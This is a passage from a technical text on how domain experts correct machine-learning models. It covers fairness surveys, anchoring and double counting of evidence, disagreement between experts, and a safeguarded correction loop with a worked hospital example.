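The law may restrict both the use of protected attributes and the harm that comes from ignoring them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment decisions that discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics. Under the interpretation Lipton and colleagues described in 2017, disparate treatment includes explicit use of such a characteristic and intentional discrimination through a proxy. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Deleting an attribute therefore does not guarantee a lawful model, and Lipton and colleagues note that the legal status of using one to reduce a disparity is debated. Rules for specific uses can be clearer. OPTN's *Modify waiting time for candidates affected by race-inclusive estimated glomerular filtration rate* records that the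 transplant network prohibited race-inclusive kidney calculations in June 2022. By contrast, the US Cotton Dust Standard of 1978 required a race-specific adjustment to lung tests to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the current standards still recommend a race-specific equation.

### Which features people consider fair

Someone has to decide which features are acceptable. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi (2018) surveyed people about whether it is fair to use particular features to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They identified eight properties that influence these judgements, including a feature's relevance, its reliability and whether the defendant had a choice about it. A person's ratings of these properties predicted with over 85% accuracy whether that person would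 consider a feature fair. Yet people disagreed considerably about which features were fair, perhaps because they rated the same feature's properties differently.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, found that people mainly care whether a feature is relevant, reliable and a cause of the outcome. They considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age or health. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites earlier work in which very liberal respondents considered the use of features in bail decisions less fair than very conservative respondents did.

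Newer surveys about medicine show less opposition to using race. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, but only 47% were comfortable with postal codes. Replacing race with a proxy for wealth, such as postal code, would therefore not necessarily make a model more acceptable to patients. Only 13% of respondents thought clinical decisions should never use race. In a US survey of 1,750 adults, 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race.

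Specialists can disagree with patients. For lung tests, 40% of respondents in the international survey preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-averaged ones. In another survey, of 66 US lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% the race-averaged ones. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a developer could easily get opposite instructions from doctors and their patients.

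*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for loan decisions, designed with the help of people who had no technical or financial background. Users could see why the model made a prediction and change the weights of its features to address unfairness, as EluciDebug's users had changed the weights of words. Because people disagree about which features are fair, they could build quite different models from the same data.

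*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) had users correct a causal graph. Users can weaken or delete links they consider unfair, such as one from sex to income, and the program then generates a new dataset that stays as close as possible to the original. On three datasets, this reduced bias significantly more than a baseline method across several fairness measures, with a small loss in predictive performance. Users also rated D-BIAS higher than an automated approach for trust, interpretability and accountability, but those ratings do not show that they chose the right links to remove. The loss in performance is also hard to interpret if the labels record discrimination.

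Whichever features people remove, they need to check the model's results for each group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. Race was not an input to the New York mortgage models, so an attribution could not have listed it, but the models' errors still followed different patterns in the two racial groups.

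## How experts' assumptions enter the model and how to check them

Over-correction fits a model to the expert's beliefs at the cost of its accuracy or fairness on the cases for which people will use it. Experts can over-correct in four ways:

- They may hold a false belief about the subject. The clinicians who rated rules for Gennatas and colleagues overestimated the risk of death for patients over 80 in otherwise fair condition, and a model changed to match their view would do the same.
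- They may anchor on whatever they saw or believed first. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring team that starts out convinced that age and income matter most. The team keeps to this even after the data point to debt-to-income ratio and recent payment history.
- They may use the same data twice, by picking up a pattern from the program's output and giving it back as their own knowledge.
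- They may remove whatever surprises them, including true discoveries. This leaves a model that can only repeat what they already think.

Unsurprising features need checking too. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, the blood-oxygen ratio was the most important feature for predicting deaths and also the one that most influenced the clinicians' ratings. A doctor who saw it at the top of an explanation would probably have approved of it, even though the model was using it as a proxy for whether the patient had a breathing tube.

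### Using the same data twice

Suppose a program estimates from its training data that the word "sturdy" has an 80% chance of being relevant to a product's rating. It shows this figure to a user who has no opinion and therefore also answers 80%. If the program treats the answer as independent evidence, it multiplies its own odds of 4 to 1 by the user's 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, although the user added no information.

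Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, proposed a way to discount such answers. They assume that users combine what the program shows them with what they already know, following the rules of probability. If $p$ is the probability on the screen and $q$ is the user's answer, the strength of the user's own evidence is

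$$\frac{A}{B} = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

Here $A$ is the likelihood of the user's own knowledge if the word is relevant, and $B$ is its likelihood if the word is irrelevant. If the user repeats the 80%, the ratio $A/B$ is 1 and the answer changes nothing. If the user answers 90%, the ratio is 9/4 = 2.25, so the program raises its odds from 4 to 9 (90%) instead of to 36 (97%).

They tested this with 48 university students and researchers and excluded three for incomplete or hasty answers. The program predicted the star ratings, from 1 to 5, of kitchen products on Amazon. It had 500 training reviews and used 824 words and phrases as features. Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 of these features was relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the program's own estimates for the other 22. The table gives the average squared error on 4,649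 test reviews.

| | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the program's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Answers used directly | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Answers after the discount | – | 1.705 |

The participants' knowledge helped even when the program counted some of the data twice. But the discount accounted for about 30% of the total improvement in the second group. It improved the predictions for all 22 participants, including ten who said they had not paid much attention to the program's estimates. Those ten may have been influenced by them without noticing, or the discount may also tone down overconfident answers.

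The program's estimates seemed to sway people. Daee and colleagues list the ten words on which the two groups differed most, and for all ten, the average answer in the group that saw the estimates had shifted toward the estimate. For example, the program gave "good" a 26% chance of being relevant. The average answer was 81% among people whose sliders started at zero and 71% among those who saw the estimate.

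Hiding the program's estimates from experts can prevent double use, but in this study, showing the estimates and discounting the experts' answers gave a lower error. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a slider that starts at zero can also anchor people. Discounting also requires experts to answer with probabilities, whereas most experts in a correction loop simply delete a feature.

The same problem affects held-out data. Daee and colleagues point out that a validation set becomes another training set once a user changes the model in response to its results. In Wu, Weld and Heer's study, users raised their development score while their test score slipped. In the electricity case, the researchers looked at plots of the test set before dropping a feature.

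### First impressions and the order of cases

Explanations can change people's beliefs before they correct a model. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that people who saw how a program weighted information began to weight it similarly. They also adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

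First impressions of a program can have a lasting effect too. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, using a program that searches cooking videos. Students who started with rules the program handled well made more mistakes because they relied on it too much. Those who started with rules it handled badly made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do.

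Explanations did not remove either effect. They made students more confident that they could predict the program's output, but the students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

These students could not correct the program. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested whether order matters when people can make corrections. Online participants saw blurred photographs with a box around the area that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. There was no actual classifier, so the researchers could control which boxes were wrong.

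In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images in a single session. Everyone saw the same images, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. On average, participants' final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the correct area in all three groups.

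The order in which people saw the model's errors had a clear effect only when the model drew wrong boxes on difficult images. In those cases, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing errors early had made them slightly less inclined to follow the model. They did not seem aware of this, since all groups gave the model about the same ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

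The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. Participants then heard that the model had been updated, and all of them saw the same second session, with 60% of the boxes correct. Final boxes in that session covered 78% of the correct area in every group. On images with wrong boxes, average coverage ranged from 68% to 70%, and the groups did not differ significantly in how far they followed the model.

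These results suggest that a developer should shuffle the cases within a session so that errors do not cluster at the beginning or the end. Many correction programs instead choose the cases the model is least certain about, which could put many errors at the start. Developers have little reason to recruit new experts for every round, as long as the current experts know that the model has changed.

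Order could matter more in expert correction than it did in the study by Pesenti and colleagues. Most of their participants could see where the face was, at least in the easy images, but a doctor deciding whether a feature is spurious often has no visible right answer. The small effect they found was on the difficult images.

### The features people choose

Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, compared the features people chose with an ideal set. They gave 43 people, mostly students and none with a background in machine learning, 24 newsgroup posts about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants had twelve minutes to highlight anything that would help a program recognise each topic, and marked about 32 features each. A program built the ideal set by using the labels of the whole collection to find the ten most predictive words for each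 topic.

The researchers measured predictive value by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a feature is present reduces uncertainty about the topic. Information gain averaged 0.078 for the ideal features and 0.035 for the ones people chose. People favoured words close in meaning to the topic, but closeness of meaning explained only 4% of the variation in information gain, so it is a poor guide to which words predict well.

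Part of the gap between participants' choices and the ideal set may reflect good judgment. No participant chose "writes", the most predictive word for medicine. Replies in newsgroups often begin with a line such as "[name] writes", so the word probably reflects posting habits in one group, much as "Posting" did in the classifier for religious newsgroups. The ideal set was ideal only for posts from the same source. Counting every departure from it as human error therefore also treats the rejection of spurious features as a mistake.

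About 40% of the participants' choices were phrases, combinations or punctuation outside the program's vocabulary, such as "for sale" together with a dollar sign. Using the participants' choices improved the classifiers on average, but the harm from poor choices depended on the algorithm. The researchers' own method, which uses the marked features to decide which training posts resemble a new one, worsened fewer participants' classifiers than a rival method did.

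### Disagreement between experts

Experts often disagree about the same explanation. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 patient episodes. The study measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.04 for the medical concepts in the explanations, 0.18 for how useful they were for deciding what to do, and −0.06 for how faithful they seemed. Ties explain some of the disagreement. When neither of two specialists called a tie on concepts, they chose the same explanation 68% of the time, which is still not far above the 50% expected by chance.

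Averaging the ratings of several experts helps, but slowly. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) had five pathologists rate explanatory texts written by language models. The reliability of a single pathologist's rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was at most 0.138. The reliability of an average over $k$ raters follows from the reliability $r$ of one:

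$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

For five pathologists this gives 0.44, which matches the study's result. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 pathologists, far more than most projects could recruit.

It is often useful to find out why experts disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which three urologists read the same 124 consultations and showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The paper distinguishes questions with a definite answer, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction, from questions like whether a note is complete enough. Disagreement about the first kind is a mistake to be resolved, while disagreement about the second can be legitimate and worth recording. For example, experts may legitimately disagree about whether it is fair to use a patient's postcode, but whether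 clerks at a hospital record a test differently has a definite answer.

A program can also give less weight to expert opinion when experts disagree. Gennatas and colleagues did this by dividing each penalty by the spread of the clinicians' answers. That formula would give an enormous penalty to any disputed rule on which all the clinicians gave the same answer, so in one version they added a constant to the spread. The spread could then change the penalty by at most 20%.

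### How giving feedback changes trust

Experts also judge whether their corrections have worked, and correcting can distort this judgment. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers three rounds of photographs in which a simulated program had marked faces with boxes. About half the participants corrected the boxes and believed the program learned from their corrections. The others only said whether each result was right. The program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%.

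People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when it was improving. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after fixing them. An expert with this distrust might keep removing features after the model no longer needs correction.

This result may not apply when people edit features. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants judged a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five most influential words. One group edited these lists. In experiments with 144 online workers and 94 students, editing had no significant effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

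Participants in all groups thought the program became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy was always 80%. Even those who gave no feedback, and had no reason to expect an update, believed this. They may have got used to the program's reasoning. An expert's impression that the model has improved is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked.

### Corrections that go out of date

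An expert's correction can become wrong over time. *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (Lalletti and Teso, 2024) studies models that keep learning from a stream of cases while the relationship between features and labels changes. Developers can monitor a model's error rate or explanations for signs of such changes. A spurious feature can hide them, because a model that relies on it will keep the same error rate as long as that feature's correlation with the label holds, whatever happens to the other features.

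Their program monitors Shapley values. If a few features receive most of the attribution, it prompts a person to check whether any of them are spurious. It then adds training examples with random values for those features, as CAIPI does. The researchers tested it on two datasets with planted spurious correlations. It detected more of the changes promptly than a similar program without feedback, which missed many changes or raised false alarms. It requested feedback at most 106 times in 40,000 cases on one dataset and five times in about 45,000 on the other.

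The first dataset also shows how feedback can become outdated. It contains simple shapes, and the true rule for labelling them changes every 10,000 cases. The planted link gave a positive label to everything green or square, but "green or square" is also one of the true rules in the sequence. Someone who had permanently banned colour and shape because of the planted link would have prevented the model from learning that rule when it took effect.

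Lalletti and Teso acknowledge that feedback may become obsolete when spurious links change over time, but they leave this to future work. Interpreting their warning sign, a model concentrating on one or two features, also requires human judgment, because those features may be the right ones. For example, one of the true rules for the shapes uses only size.

### A loop that can detect over-correction

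A developer can add six safeguards to the ordinary correction loop, each aimed at a particular failure.

1. Before retraining, the expert writes down the reason for the change, where the reason came from and what effect they expect. A prediction that fails can expose a false belief. If the only source is the program's own output, the expert may be using the same data twice.
2. Someone outside the loop seals a shifted test set until the team has made its last correction. This prevents the team from choosing changes that happen to suit the test cases.
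3. The developer compares the correction with the removal of random features of similar importance. Otherwise the expert might get credit for a gain that would have followed from almost any simplification of the model.
4. The results include the accuracy and error rates of each group, so that a gain for the majority cannot hide harm to a minority.
5. Several experts judge the feature separately, with the cases in a different random order for each. This makes it less likely that one person's false belief, first impression or dislike of surprises decides the matter. The developer keeps their reasons as well as their votes.
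6. The developer keeps the old model and the removed data, and notes which events should prompt a review. This prevents a correction from outlasting the conditions that justified it.

The comparison with random removals needs some care. The importance of a feature should be the accuracy the model loses on the development set when the developer removes the feature and retrains, because a Shapley value can understate the importance of correlated features. If $m$ of $n$ random removals do at least as well as the expert's on the sealed test set, the probability of such a result under random choice is roughly

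$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

With nine comparisons, this cannot fall below 10%, so a model with few features can provide only weak evidence. The developer should choose the comparisons in advance and leave the test set unused until all the models are scored together.

None of this would resolve the asthma case, where even a sealed test set from a second hospital could make a good correction look wrong. Corrections of this kind of fault have to be judged mostly by the written reason for them and the other experts' opinions.

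### A sample record

In an invented example, a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will return as emergencies within 30 days. It uses several hundred features, and a second hospital is about to adopt it. A doctor sees "missed appointments" near the top of an explanation and asks the developer to remove it. The safeguards would leave a record like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
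| Change | Remove the number of missed appointments in the past year; keep the data and the old model |
| Reason | Clerks at the first hospital record late cancellations as missed appointments; those at the second do not |
| Source | The doctor's experience with the booking desk, recalled after seeing the explanation |
| Expected effect | Accuracy at the second hospital rises by at least 2 points, and no group loses more than 1 point |
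| Other experts | A nurse agrees. A social worker objects that patients without transport miss appointments and later return as emergencies |
| Sealed test | 2,000 patients at the second hospital: accuracy rises from 77.8% to 78.4% |
| Random removals | 21 of 99 do at least as well |
| Town patients (1,600) | Accuracy rises from 79% to 81% |
| Rural patients (400) | Accuracy falls from 73% to 68% |
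| Decision | Restore the feature and ask the clerks to record cancellations separately |
| Review | When either hospital changes its booking system or its patient transport |

The correction raised overall accuracy, so someone who checked only that figure would have kept it. But the gain was smaller than the doctor predicted, and a random removal would have done as well about 22% of the time. The loss among rural patients is harder to attribute to chance. If the removal made 30 correct predictions wrong in this group and 10 wrong ones correct, the net loss is 20 correct predictions, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

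The doctor may well have been right about the clerks. The mistake was assuming that a badly recorded feature contained nothing useful, and the social worker's objection pointed to what it did contain. A full record would also list how many patients in each group the model wrongly flagged or missed, since accuracy alone does not show which kind of error increased. Separating cancellations from missed appointments may solve the problem, but the developer will need a new sealed test set to check, because the team chose this repair after seeing the old set's results.
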